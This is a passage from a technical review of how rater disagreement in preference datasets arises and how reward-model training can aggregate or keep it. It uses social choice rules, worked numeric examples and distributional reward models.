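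Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than rater error, and that over 75% involve things like verbosity, complexity or an unclear prompt. Their error category doesn't support the first conclusion, because it covers faults in the responses, such as invented facts, which divide raters when some miss them or consider them minor. The taxonomy has no category for slips such as clicking the wrong button, so it can't show how common they are. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) nevertheless reports the result as showing that pure rater error accounts for fewer than 25% of disagreements.

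A bigger problem is that the researchers didn't ask the raters why they chose as they did. Nearly any two responses differ in length, format or style, so someone looking for a cause of disagreement can almost always find a plausible one, even when one rater just made a mistake. When one answer has 356 words and the other 53, for example, verbosity may well be the cause, but the difference in length doesn't prove it. Labelling some pairs on which the raters agreed in the same way would have been a useful check. If 40% of those pairs also differed noticeably in length, verbosity would explain much less of the disagreement.

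Some of the labels also fit more than one source of disagreement. Two raters who disagree about verbosity may weigh it differently, but they may also draw different conclusions from length, since PRISM participants rated longer answers as more factual. A disagreement about complexity may come from a problem with the prompt, if one rater imagines the user as a physicist and the other imagines a child.

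People do disagree about length and format, and differences in taste could easily be the main cause. But Zhang and colleagues' evidence shows what raters could have disagreed about, not why they did. Asking the same raters again a few weeks later would help, since they should repeat choices that reflect a settled taste but usually wouldn't repeat a mistake.

### Whether background predicts judgement

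If disagreement reflects people's values, their backgrounds might help to predict it. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PLURIHARMS* by asking 100 people in the US to rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts, on a scale from 0 (a question about the weather in Seattle) to 100 (a request for help trafficking children). The team generated over 62,000 candidate prompts and chose mostly from the middle of the range, where it expected people to disagree.

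People who had experienced more abuse online or were more frequent social media users gave higher harm ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. Race, income, sexual orientation and the importance of religion didn't independently predict ratings. Together, demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variance in ratings, or 6.9% when the model included interactions between traits. Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved self-harm or crime, explained 27.3% in a separate model.

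Li and colleagues argue that 2.3% looks small because most of the variation is between prompts. This is fair, since a rater's education is the same for all 150 prompts and can only help explain why she is stricter or more lenient overall. But strictness isn't a weight, and if raters with different traits used different weights, those traits would change how much particular features of a prompt matter. The team did find such effects, but they were small. For example, race, sexual orientation and political affiliation each increased the influence of harm to children, with a coefficient of only about 0.03.

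The statistical significance of the trait effects may also be overstated. The team's model allowed for differences between prompts, but apparently not for the similarity among the 150 ratings each person gave. Although there were 15,000 ratings, the trait comparisons were between only 100 people.

Predicting individual ratings gives better evidence of lasting differences between raters. When GPT-4.1 saw 100 of a person's ratings, its predictions for the remaining 50 prompts were off by about 20 points on average, compared with about 25 when it saw everyone's average ratings instead. The error was 23 points when it saw a summary of the person's values that it had written from the same 100 ratings. Some of the gain may come from learning how a person uses the scale, but people evidently differ in ways that their demographics mostly miss. PRISM supports this, since adding demographics there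 made predictions slightly worse.

Raters' backgrounds don't identify the careless ones either. Ghafouri and colleagues looked in the same dataset for traits that predict inconsistency and found that demographics, ideology and psychology had little or no effect.

### How models handle divisive responses

Some developers use language models in place of human raters, and these models match people's ratings less well where people disagree. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 people rate each of 750 responses to open-ended prompts, which have many good answers. They compared the average ratings with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four models prompted to act as judges. The correlations were substantially lower for the responses on which people's ratings varied most, and also for responses of similar quality.

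Part of this fall comes from noise in the average ratings. If 25 ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, their average has a standard error of 0.24, compared with 0.12 for ratings half as spread out. Even a perfect model would therefore match the average less closely on divisive responses. Jiang and colleagues' most divisive groups also contained only 15 to 120 responses.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) looks at individual texts rather than averages, using 14 studies in which people sorted texts into categories. For each text, the researchers checked whether two people agreed, then compared a model's answer with a third person's. Models agreed with the third person much less often on texts the first two had disagreed on, and they also disagreed more with one another on those texts. The researchers conclude that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguous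 texts or instructions.

A developer who replaces four human raters with one language model judge may not find out when people would have disagreed. Zhang and colleagues found that a language model judge declared a winner in 74% of the MultiPref response pairs where raters disagreed and 73% of those where they agreed. In HelpSteer2, the figures were 57% and 65%. When human raters were split between a response that complied with a request and one that refused, the judge chose the compliant one 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. Reward models trained in the usual way are similarly decisive.

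### Disagreement as error

The traditional view is that every question has a right answer, so when raters disagree, at least one is wrong. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) cites a 1979 model by Dawid and Skene as the classic way to recover the right answer from many unreliable raters. The model estimates each rater's error rates and gives reliable raters more influence. Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. If the first says A and the others say B, the odds are

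$$\frac{0.9}{0.1} : \left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^2 = 9 : 2.25$$

so A is the right answer with a probability of 80%, although a majority vote would pick B.

The main argument for treating disagreement as error is that errors damage training. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the 321,600 preferences in HH-RLHF, a widely used public dataset of human comparisons, are noisy, and warns that reward models memorise the mistakes. If that estimate is right, cleaning the data matters more than most improvements to the training method. But counting mistaken preferences requires an independent standard for the correct one, and none exists for a choice between a long answer and a short one.

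Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some raters have no preference to record, which can be true even when a question has no correct answer. They cite Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related, which suggests that many had no real opinion. People answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. A developer who treats those answers as diverse values will fit a model to preferences the raters don't have.

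### Disagreement as information

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, argue for keeping disagreement. They asked people which relation, such as "treats" or "causes", a medical sentence expressed between two terms. Everyone agreed on a sentence that called antibiotics the first treatment for typhus. People disagreed about a sentence saying that DDT was used against the insects that spread typhus when antibiotics were scarce. That sentence only hints that antibiotics treat the disease, so the disagreement correctly shows that it is vague.

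They also argue that stricter instructions can hide disagreement without improving the answers. One set of guidelines told raters to treat geographical relations as permanent, so a sentence saying that Monica Lewinsky "came here to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital" counted as placing her in the capital. Raters who follow this rule will agree with each other on an answer that most readers would reject.

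Consulting experts doesn't always help. Aroyo and Welty's medical experts agreed on only 30% of sentences. They sometimes marked a causal relation because they knew it was true, even though the sentence didn't state it.

Aroyo and Welty go too far when they claim that truth outside mathematics is entirely relative, since the safe dose of a medicine doesn't depend on what raters believe. In practice they also discard some dissenting answers, dropping raters who consistently disagree with the crowd and don't generally agree with anyone else. They first set aside the vaguest sentences so that nobody is penalised for getting difficult ones. They needed about 15 raters per sentence before the spread of answers settled, while most preference datasets have three or four at most.

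*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) extends the argument to machine learning in general. Plank notes that projects try to minimise variation because they assume a single correct answer, and so neglect real disagreement, subjective judgements and questions with several plausible answers. She collects datasets that include every rater's answer. If a dataset contains only the majority's answer, nobody can recover the minority's answers from it. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that aggregation determines which interpretations a model can learn from.

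### When to filter and when to keep

The traditional view is right about slips. The developer wants to remove them, and can do so by asking again or adding raters. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) proposes a compromise of deleting logically inconsistent answers and treating the remaining disagreement as real. But a rater who misreads a response usually gives an answer that is logically consistent though wrong, so this rule will keep most slips.

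The traditional view also holds when raters read a response differently and someone can check the facts. Voting is a poor way to check them, because crowd workers miss errors in confident responses, and most may miss the same one. One knowledgeable person who looks up the dose is better than ten who don't. If raters disagree about whether a response sounds warm, there is no fact to look up, so their different answers are worth keeping.

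Aroyo and Welty say that disagreement between raters is information. When a prompt is unclear, the disagreement is information about the prompt. Fitting different weights to the raters would then be a mistake, since they may want the same things. It would be better to rewrite the prompt or train the model to ask users what they meant.

When raters weigh the attributes differently, they disagree about what the model should do, and there is no error to correct. An expert who adjudicates between Raters 1 and 2 can only replace their weights with the expert's own. Filtering is no more neutral, because removing the scores furthest from the rest, as NVIDIA did for HelpSteer2, tends to remove the least common weights.

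The same is true of values outside the list, but they are harder to keep. A developer can record Rater 2's weights and use them later, but the veal objector's preference looks like a mistake in data that covers only helpfulness, correctness and brevity. Someone has to ask her why she chose the mushrooms to learn that it wasn't a mistake, and then decide whether her reason should be a separate attribute.

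## Combining many raters' weights into one vector

Some raters will still weigh the attributes differently after a developer has removed careless mistakes, clarified prompts and checked facts. If the model takes one preference vector at a time, the developer then needs an aggregation rule, which combines many raters' judgements into one. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting and other group decisions, offers several such rules, and they can pick different winners from the same raters' answers.

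### Five rules on one case

Suppose three raters each divide a total weight of 1 between helpfulness and safety. Two put 0.9 on helpfulness and one puts 0.1. Three responses are scored from 0 to 1 on each attribute. X is helpful but unsafe (1, 0), Y is safe but useless (0, 1), and Z is a compromise (0.6, 0.6). The table shows each rater's weighted sum for each response.

| Rater | Weight on helpfulness | X | Y | Z |
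|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

The developer could use the mean or median of the three weights. She could ignore the weights and hold a majority vote between each pair of responses. The Borda count gives a response 2 points for each rater who ranks it first and 1 for each who ranks it second. The worst-off rule picks the response whose lowest score from any rater is highest.

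| Rule | X | Y | Z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean weight (0.63) | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.60 | X |
| Median weight (0.9) | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.60 | X |
| Majority vote (contests won) | 2 | 0 | 1 | X |
| Borda count (points) | 4 | 2 | 3 | X |
| Worst-off rater's score | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | Z |

Four rules pick X, but the mean does so only narrowly. Z wins at any weight between 0.4 and 0.6, so a slightly more cautious panel would have changed that result. The median stays at 0.9 whatever weight Rater 3 gives.

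With two attributes and an odd number of raters, the median weight always favors the same response in a pair as a majority vote. As the weight on one attribute, such as helpfulness, rises, a rater's preference between the two responses switches at most once, so the rater with the median weight is on the majority's side.

With three attributes, majority votes can form a cycle. Suppose three raters have weights of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.1, 0.6), and each of three responses scores 1 on a different attribute and 0 on the others. Two raters prefer the first response to the second, two prefer the second to the third, and two prefer the third to the first. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) describes a rule that drops the majority with the smallest margin, but here all three margins are equal.

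Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can always produce a consistent order, respect unanimous preferences and rank each pair without regard to the other options, unless it follows one person's ranking. The theorem doesn't apply to averaging weights because averaging uses numbers instead of rankings, but the numbers then have to mean the same thing for every rater.

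### Averaging weights and averaging scores

With weighted sums, averaging the raters' weights gives the same result as averaging their total scores. If rater i puts weight wᵢ on helpfulness, and a response scores h on helpfulness and s on safety, then

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\big[w_i h + (1-w_i)s\big] = \bar{w}\,h + (1-\bar{w})\,s$$

where w̄ is the mean weight. In the example, the average total for X is (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1)/3 = 0.63, the same as in the table. A developer who averages weights is therefore choosing whatever gives the raters the highest average score.

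*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) justifies combining people's preferences as a weighted sum with a 1955 theorem by John Harsanyi. If a group's preferences follow the usual axioms for decisions under risk, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. The theorem doesn't determine how much each member should count.

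The equation assumes that all raters give a response the same attribute scores. Suppose Rater A puts a weight of 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.1 on safety, and scores response P as 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety. Rater B's weights and scores are the reverse, so both raters give P a weighted total of 0.9. Both score response Q as 0.6 on each attribute, for a total of 0.6. If the developer averages the weights and the attribute scores separately, P gets 0.5 and Q still gets 0.6, so Q ranks above P even though both raters prefer P.

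The raters' scales must also be comparable. Making each rater's weights sum to one assumes that they all have the same amount at stake. If the choice matters twice as much to Rater 3 as to the others, her scores double, and the totals become 2.0 for X and 2.4 for Z. Z wins whenever the choice matters more than 1.2 times as much to her. These stakes can't be inferred from the raters' choices. Averaging their raw coefficients would give more influence to the consistent raters, who may not be the ones who care most.

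### Raters who exaggerate

The third premise is that raters report honestly. Suppose Z is slightly better and scores 0.62 on both attributes. X still wins at the mean weight of 0.63. If Rater 3 claims to put no weight on helpfulness, the mean falls to 0.6, Z wins, and the winner's score under her true weights rises from 0.1 to 0.62. Raters 1 and 2 can respond by claiming a weight of 1, which raises the mean to 0.67 and makes X win again. Once everybody exaggerates, the mean only shows how many raters favor each attribute.

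The median removes this incentive when there are two attributes. A rater can move the median only by reporting a weight on the other side of it from the one she wants, which moves it further from her preference. With more attributes, taking the median for each one can fail to give a usable vector. If three raters each put all their weight on a different attribute, the median for every attribute is 0.

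*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) estimates each rater's weights from their comparisons, then takes the median of each weight across raters. This protects only approximately against raters who misreport their preferences, because the estimates contain errors and the method handles those errors cautiously. A rater who exaggerates how much she cares about an attribute can raise her own estimated weight, which may raise the median but can't lower it.

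Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that two other rules give raters no reason to lie, provided their preferences are weighted sums. One holds a separate vote on each choice the model faces and counts strong and weak preferences equally. The other picks a rater at random and does what she wants. In the original example, picking a rater at random gives X two-thirds of the time and Y one-third, for an average score of 0.54. Always choosing X would average 0.63, and always choosing Z 0.60. Given this lower score, the developer might reasonably prefer to tolerate some exaggeration, especially from paid raters who have little interest in how the model turns out.

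### The rule inside pooled training

Most developers pool all the comparisons without choosing an aggregation rule and fit one Bradley-Terry reward model, as if one person had made them all. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this amounts to a Borda count when the choices depend on something the model can't observe, such as which rater made them. The fitted rewards rank responses by their average chance of beating another response.

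*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof. At the best fit, each response's average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate. A higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, so ranking responses by reward must give the same order as ranking them by actual average win rate. In the example, X beats a random rival 67% of the time, Z 50% and Y 33%. The fitted rewards are about 0.47 for X, 0 for Z and −0.47 for Y. The model predicts that X beats Z 61% of the time and Y 72% of the time. The true figure is 67% for both, so each prediction is wrong but their average is right.

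The theorem assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give each response any score, and it requires every pair of responses to be compared equally often. Halpern and colleagues' version allows some responses to appear more often than others, but the Borda count then depends on how often each one appears.

The result of a Borda count can also change when the developer adds a near-copy of a response. Suppose Rater 3 gives helpfulness a weight of 0.45 instead of 0.1, so that she ranks Z first, Y second and X last. Each response gets a point for every response ranked below it, so X and Z now tie with 4 points each. If the developer adds a reworded version of Y, Z wins by 7 points to 6, even though no rater has changed their mind about X and Z and two of the three still prefer X. Rater 3 could also have caused the tie by lying, simply by ranking Z above her real favourite, Y.

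Language models often produce many versions of the same answer, so this can easily happen. According to Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy's *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026), a 2025 method by Procaccia and others weights the comparisons to make the fit robust to near-copies. Another option, which many developers already use, is to take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the model. Halpern and colleagues point out that this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority votes they win. Under that rule, X would win with or without the copy.

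Neither rule accounts for how much a choice matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about grants for low-income students. Suppose that mentioning a grant takes 1 point from each of 80 well-off students and gives 10 points to each of 20 poorer students. The average student gains 1.2 points, but 80% of the comparisons favour leaving the grant out, so the trained chatbot will stop mentioning it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average from comparisons alone. They also show that the Borda count gives the right order when the hidden differences act like the same random noise on every response. But they warn that favouring the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

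Their experiment shows how pooling comparisons can set a trade-off by accident. They trained reward models on HH-RLHF, in which raters judged some pairs of responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They then tested the models on pairs containing a safe response and a harmful one produced by a jailbreak, a prompt written to get round a model's safeguards. The model trained on the harmlessness comparisons scored the harmful response higher 3.7% of the time, compared with 52.4% for the model trained on the helpfulness comparisons and 25.1% for the one trained on both. These models were small by today's standards, but the problem doesn't depend on size. The mixture of comparisons determined how much harmlessness counted, and no rater had stated that weight.

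### Overruling a unanimous preference

The Borda count never ranks a response below one that every rater likes less. Pooled training can, because a real reward model can't fit every possible set of scores. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that this can happen when the reward model is a weighted sum of fixed attributes. Fitting such a model with the Bradley-Terry formula, or any of a broad class of similar formulas, can reverse a preference that all raters share. It can also reverse majority preferences that some other set of weights would have respected.

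Their counterexample has six responses scored on two attributes, called detail and warmth here. Response A scores 2 for detail and 1 for warmth, B scores 1 and 1, and C scores 0 and 0. Each has a copy with very slightly less detail. The copy of C also gains half as much warmth as it loses in detail. Two-thirds of the raters like both qualities and give warmth four times the weight of detail. The others dislike detail and don't care about warmth. Everyone prefers the copy of C to the original, the first group because it is warmer and the second because it is less detailed.

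Two-thirds of raters prefer A to B, and the same two-thirds prefer B to C. The fitted model must therefore assign the same difference in reward between A and B as between B and C. A has one more point of detail than B, while B has one more point of both detail and warmth than C, so the differences in reward can be equal only if warmth has no weight. The model then rewards only detail and ranks C above its copy.

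Averaging the raters' own weights would have avoided this. If every rater's weighted sum favours the same response, the averaged weights favour it too, as long as the raters share the same attribute scores. Comparisons record only which response won, so the pooled model did not reflect how much the first group cares about warmth. The example uses a negative weight on detail, which preference vectors normally exclude, but the same disagreement could arise with positive weights if a developer listed brevity as a separate attribute.

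Ge and colleagues also designed a rule that respects unanimous and majority preferences. It fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it considers the responses that a weighted sum could put there without reversing a unanimous preference, and picks the one with the most majority wins. The rule assumes that a weighted sum can reproduce each rater's full ranking. They present the work as theory and don't claim that it outperforms current training.

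Later work supports the main result. Nasipuri and colleagues found a wrong set of weights in the original proof, but the error can be corrected, and the weights in the example above produce the preferences described. They also report a 2026 proof by Hollender and Kraiczy that the failures persist with certain curved reward functions. Unanimous preferences are safe if the comparisons cover every direction of difference between responses evenly, but majority preferences still aren't.

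Nasipuri and colleagues then measured how often the failures happen. In their data, groups of five people each ranked four AI-written statements on a topic for debate. They fitted a weighted sum of 768 text features to the rankings for 500 questions. The Bradley-Terry fit reversed 2.2% of the unanimous preferences and 22.7% of the other majority preferences. Their own method, which penalises reversals directly, reduced these to 0.4% and 1.7%. They seem to have tested both methods on the rankings used for fitting, so the improvement on new statements may be smaller.

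### Protecting the worst-off group

A developer who thinks 0.1 is too low for Rater 3 can build the worst-off rule into training. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) does this for groups of raters. It proves that pooled training can leave a group with a worse model than one trained for that group alone. Its lower bound on this gap grows as the group gets smaller and its preferences more unusual.

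The method infers each rater's group from her choices, so it doesn't require group labels. It starts with several reward models and assigns each rater to the one that best predicts her choices. It then refits each model to its own raters and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. At each step of training the language model, the method finds the group with the lowest reward and updates the language model to raise that reward.

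The first test of MaxMin-RLHF used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to write film reviews. Of the simulated raters, 80% wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary training produced positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short.

A later experiment used Tulu2-7B, a larger open model, with GPT-4 simulating three pairs of rater groups with conflicting preferences. GPT-4 also judged how often each trained model's answers beat the original model's. In one pair, the MaxMin model won 57.5% of the time by the first group's standards and 60.0% by the second's. A model trained on a pool with ten times as many raters from the first group as from the second won 55.1% and 45.1%.

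That comparison overstates the method's gain, since MaxMin-RLHF seems to have learned its groups from an evenly split pool. The evenly split pooled model won 56.0% and 52.0%, so MaxMin-RLHF gained 1.5 and 8 points. In the other two pairs it gained between 0.8 and 2.9 points, which is small for a test on 50 prompts. Simulated raters with clearly opposed tastes are also easier to sort into groups than people, whose weights change from one conversation to the next.

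The worst-off rule depends even more than the mean does on raters using comparable scales. Suppose a fourth rater dislikes all three responses and gives X 0.05, Y 0.10 and Z 0.04. The rule now picks Y, because Y's lowest score, 0.10, is higher than the lowest score of X or Z. The fourth rater prefers Y to Z by only 0.06, while Raters 1 and 2 each lose 0.5 compared with Z.

Setting a minimum score for each rater is less extreme than the worst-off rule. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to maximise the average score while limiting the harm to any person or group, and the worst-off rule is a special case of their method. With a floor of 0.3 in the three-rater example, a model could give X 60% of the time and Z 40%. Rater 3 would get 0.3 and the average would be 0.62, slightly below the 0.63 for always giving X. The developer still has to choose the floor, but a floor is easier to explain to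 the people it affects than a Borda count.

Tchebycheff scalarization with equal weights protects the weakest attribute instead of the worst-off rater. In *MINT*, Tu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) had a model write eight candidate replies at each turn of a conversation, scored each for practical progress and emotional support, and trained the model to prefer the reply whose lower score was highest. In emotional support conversations, the lower of the two scores rose from an average of 0.37 to 0.64. The same language model judge picked the training examples and scored the results, so part of the gain may reflect that judge's biases. In the three-rater example, this rule picks Z without any input from the raters, although the developer could have asked them whether the two attributes deserve equal weight.

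### Who is on the panel

The result of every rule except the worst-off rule depends heavily on how many raters of each kind the developer recruits. If a share s of the panel puts 0.9 on helpfulness and the rest put 0.1, the mean weight is 0.1 + 0.8s. X wins when s is above 62.5%, Y wins when it is below 37.5%, and Z wins in between. Adding one more person like Rater 3 to the original panel lowers the mean from 0.63 to 0.5 and changes the winner to Z.

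Chakraborty and colleagues measured this effect on a pooled reward model by varying the ratio of raters from two groups. The table shows how often the model correctly predicted each group's preferences.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

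Most of the decline for the smaller side happens between the first two rows. When one side has twice as many raters as the other, the model already does slightly worse than a coin toss for the smaller side, probably because it has learned the opposite of what those raters want. A developer can't assume that raters who make up a third of the panel will have a third of the influence.

Developers can correct an unrepresentative panel by counting raters in proportion to their group's share of the population, but only if they can tell which group each rater belongs to. Suppose eight of ten raters resemble Rater 1 and two resemble Rater 3, but users split evenly. Counting the two groups equally lowers the panel's mean weight from 0.74 to 0.5. Demographic traits explained very little of how people rated harmful prompts, so a panel that matches the census on age and sex could still have unusual preferences.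 Drawing raters at random from the population would be better, though small panels will sometimes give the wrong result. If 65% of users resemble Rater 1, a random panel of 100 will still pick Z about 30% of the time.

The developer also has to decide whose preferences should count. Users are the natural choice for deciding how long answers should be. But safety also affects people who never use the model, such as the neighbours of someone who asks it how to make a bomb, and a sample of users leaves them out.

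### One vector or several

The developer could avoid much of this by giving each group its own vector. In the three-rater example, Raters 1 and 2 would get X and Rater 3 would get Y, so each rater would get a response that scores 0.9. No single response would score nearly as well across all three. The next section covers models that keep raters' differences this way.

Separate vectors have drawbacks too. The developer has to sort people into groups, and anyone put in the wrong group gets a model tuned to other people's tastes. The differences in weights may also be too small or unstable to be worth fitting, since personal weights didn't improve predictions in PRISM. And if a response affects other people, letting each user choose the weight on safety ignores those people's interests.

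If the developer publishes one vector, everybody can see what the model is supposed to do and argue about it. Pooled training gives them nothing to argue about, which is why *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) compares the loss function in pooled training to "a hidden ballot box". But the published vector may not match any rater's weights. None of the three raters puts 0.63 on helpfulness. The developer would also have to publish the scales behind that number.

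The choice between a single weight and separate weights can differ by attribute. Brevity, tone and format mostly affect the person reading, so separate weights make sense for them if people's preferences are stable enough to measure. For safety, a single published weight seems better, set by a panel that includes people other than users, with a floor to protect those who would lose most.

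## Fitting models that keep the differences between raters

A developer who decides against a single vector of weights can train the model to predict how much raters will disagree about a response, to learn something about each rater, or to take its weights from the prompt. The developer can also leave disputed cases out of training. These methods need very different amounts of data and suit different causes of disagreement.

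### Predicting a spread of rewards

An ordinary reward model's single score hides disagreement between raters. Zhang and colleagues, who sorted the causes of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, trained a model that gives two numbers, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. It treats a rater's opinion of a response as a random draw from a normal distribution with that mean and spread. The gap between a rater's opinions of A and B is then normal too:

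$$r_A - r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_A - \mu_B,\;\; \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B\big)$$

The correlation ρ is there because a rater who likes one of two similar responses will probably like the other. Zhang and colleagues set ρ in proportion to the share of raters who called the pair a tie, and use it only in training.

Cut points convert the gap into an answer. A gap between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a clear preference. The table shows the predicted answers for two pairs of responses. In both pairs, A's mean is half a point higher than B's and ρ is 0, but each response has a standard deviation of 1 in the first pair and 0.3 in the second.

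| Answer | Standard deviation of 1 | Standard deviation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| A is clearly better | 24% | 1% |
| A is slightly better | 26% | 49% |
| Tie | 26% | 49% |
| B is slightly better | 16% | 1% |
| B is clearly better | 8% | 0% |

Training compares these predictions with the raters' real answers, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_{a} p_a \log\frac{p_a}{q_a}$$

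where p_a is the share of raters who gave answer a and q_a is the predicted share. If four raters each give a different one of the first four answers, the loss is 0.10 for the wide spread and 1.31 for the narrow one. Training therefore widens the spread wherever raters' answers scatter.

Zhang and colleagues find disputed pairs by taking the gap between the two means and subtracting a multiple of the two standard deviations. A low result marks a pair as disputed. They tested whether this picks out pairs where some raters clearly preferred one response and others clearly preferred the other. They measured AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random disputed pair as more disputed than a random undisputed one, so guessing scores 0.5. On MultiPref the new model scored 0.615 and a Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels scored 0.458, though they predicted raters' choices equally well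 (66.4% and 66.3%). A Bradley-Terry model trained on every rater's answer scored 0.438, so keeping all the answers doesn't help if the model can't represent disagreement.

An AUROC of 0.615 is still modest. Disputed pairs of this kind make up 11% of MultiPref. If a developer flags the 11% of pairs that look most disputed, about 19% of the flagged pairs will be disputed, assuming the detector's scores are normally distributed with the same spread for disputed and other pairs. The detector is accurate enough for choosing which pairs to send to more raters, but too unreliable for deciding automatically how the model should treat them.

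On HelpSteer2, where raters scored each response directly, another version did better at this task. It predicts the probability of each of the five scores, then multiplies the probability of the lowest score by that of the highest. Its AUROC was 0.648, compared with 0.582 for the mean-and-variance model, though it predicted choices slightly less accurately (65.9% against 68.4%). Five separate probabilities can represent raters who split into two opposed groups. If half the raters give a 1 and half give a 5, a normal distribution would make 3 the most likely score, even though nobody gave it.

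Zhang and colleagues also used this version to check WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges responses to real users' requests. They ranked the prompts by how divisive five leading models' responses looked, and read the top 50. In 21 of them, the responses differed over whether to comply or refuse, and the judge preferred the compliant response every time. Another eight prompts were unclear, and in six of these a model asked the user to clarify. The model that asked lost in five of the six. Zhang and colleagues recommend removing such prompts from general benchmarks, which seems right for measuring ability. But a developer who removes them needs another test of how the model handles contested requests.

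### Distributions of any shape

*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption of a normal distribution. Its model starts with random noise and removes it step by step, as image generators do, but produces a set of attribute scores instead of a picture.

In training, a frozen language model first converts the prompt and response into a list of numbers. The program then takes the scores r₀ that the response received and mixes them with random noise ε:

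$$r_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\; r_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

where ᾱ_t falls from about 1 to about 0 as the step t rises, so later steps are noisier. A small network receives the noisy scores, the step and the numbers for the text, and learns to predict the noise. The loss is the average squared error, counted only over the attributes that someone scored. This lets the team combine 569,000 examples from several datasets, covering 19 attributes in total, although each example has scores for only some of them.

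To score a new response, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in ten steps, which produces one plausible set of scores. Repeating this 32 times gives 32 sets, which can form two or three separate clusters if the training data did.

Wang and colleagues compared the predicted distributions with repeated human ratings from HelpSteer2, which uses a scale from 0 to 4. About 24% of responses had both low and high helpfulness ratings. They measured error with the Wasserstein distance, which is how far ratings must move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. For helpfulness, the distance was 0.80 points, compared with 1.03 for a baseline that predicts the same overall distribution for every response. This is an improvement, but 0.80 is still a large error on a four-point range. For correctness, the model did better than the baseline on this measure (0.85 compared with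 1.02) but slightly worse on two others.

The model predicted separate clusters of helpfulness ratings for 63% of the responses with both low and high ratings. It also predicted them for 38% of the responses whose ratings were within one point of each other, so two predicted clusters don't prove that raters were split into two groups.

The diffusion model averaged 66.2 across six benchmarks, compared with 62.3 for a model that predicts one value per attribute and 64.1 for one that predicts a fixed set of quantiles. Wang and colleagues consider these the closest comparisons because the models learned from the same data. But much of the advantage comes from one benchmark, RMB, where the diffusion model scored 78.0, the single-value model 64.6 and the quantile model 61.1. Without RMB, the quantile model is slightly ahead of the diffusion model, 64.7 to 63.9. Skywork-Reward-V2, an ordinary single-score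 model of similar size trained on other data, averages 76.9, so the training data seems to matter more than the form of the prediction.

The distributions were more useful for identifying unreliable judgements. If response A beats B in a fraction p of the sampled rewards, the uncertainty is 1 − |2p − 1|, which is 1 when p is 0.5 and 0.2 when p is 0.9. After the team rejected the 30% most uncertain pairs, accuracy on RMB's helpfulness comparisons rose from 80.8% to 88.1%. An ordinary reward model could also decline to judge pairs with a small gap in score, so the distribution may not account for the whole gain.

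Wang and colleagues also used the spread when the model had to choose among several responses. They subtracted 0.4 standard deviations from each response's mean reward, which improved the results slightly, by less than 0.4 points in every test. This use deserves more caution, because if the spread reflects differences in taste, the rule settles them without consulting the raters, by favouring responses that nobody minds over responses that many people love and a few dislike.

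The team still needs one number for training, so it averages the samples and then averages the 19 attributes, which amounts to using a preference vector with equal weights. Predicting the spread of raters' scores doesn't remove the need to decide how much each attribute counts.

### One vector per rater, pulled towards the group

The spread of raters' weights shows how much they disagree, but not what each rater wants. To give each person a suitable response, a developer needs that person's weights, but estimates from one person's choices are usually very rough. The standard remedy is shrinkage, which moves each estimate part of the way towards the group average.

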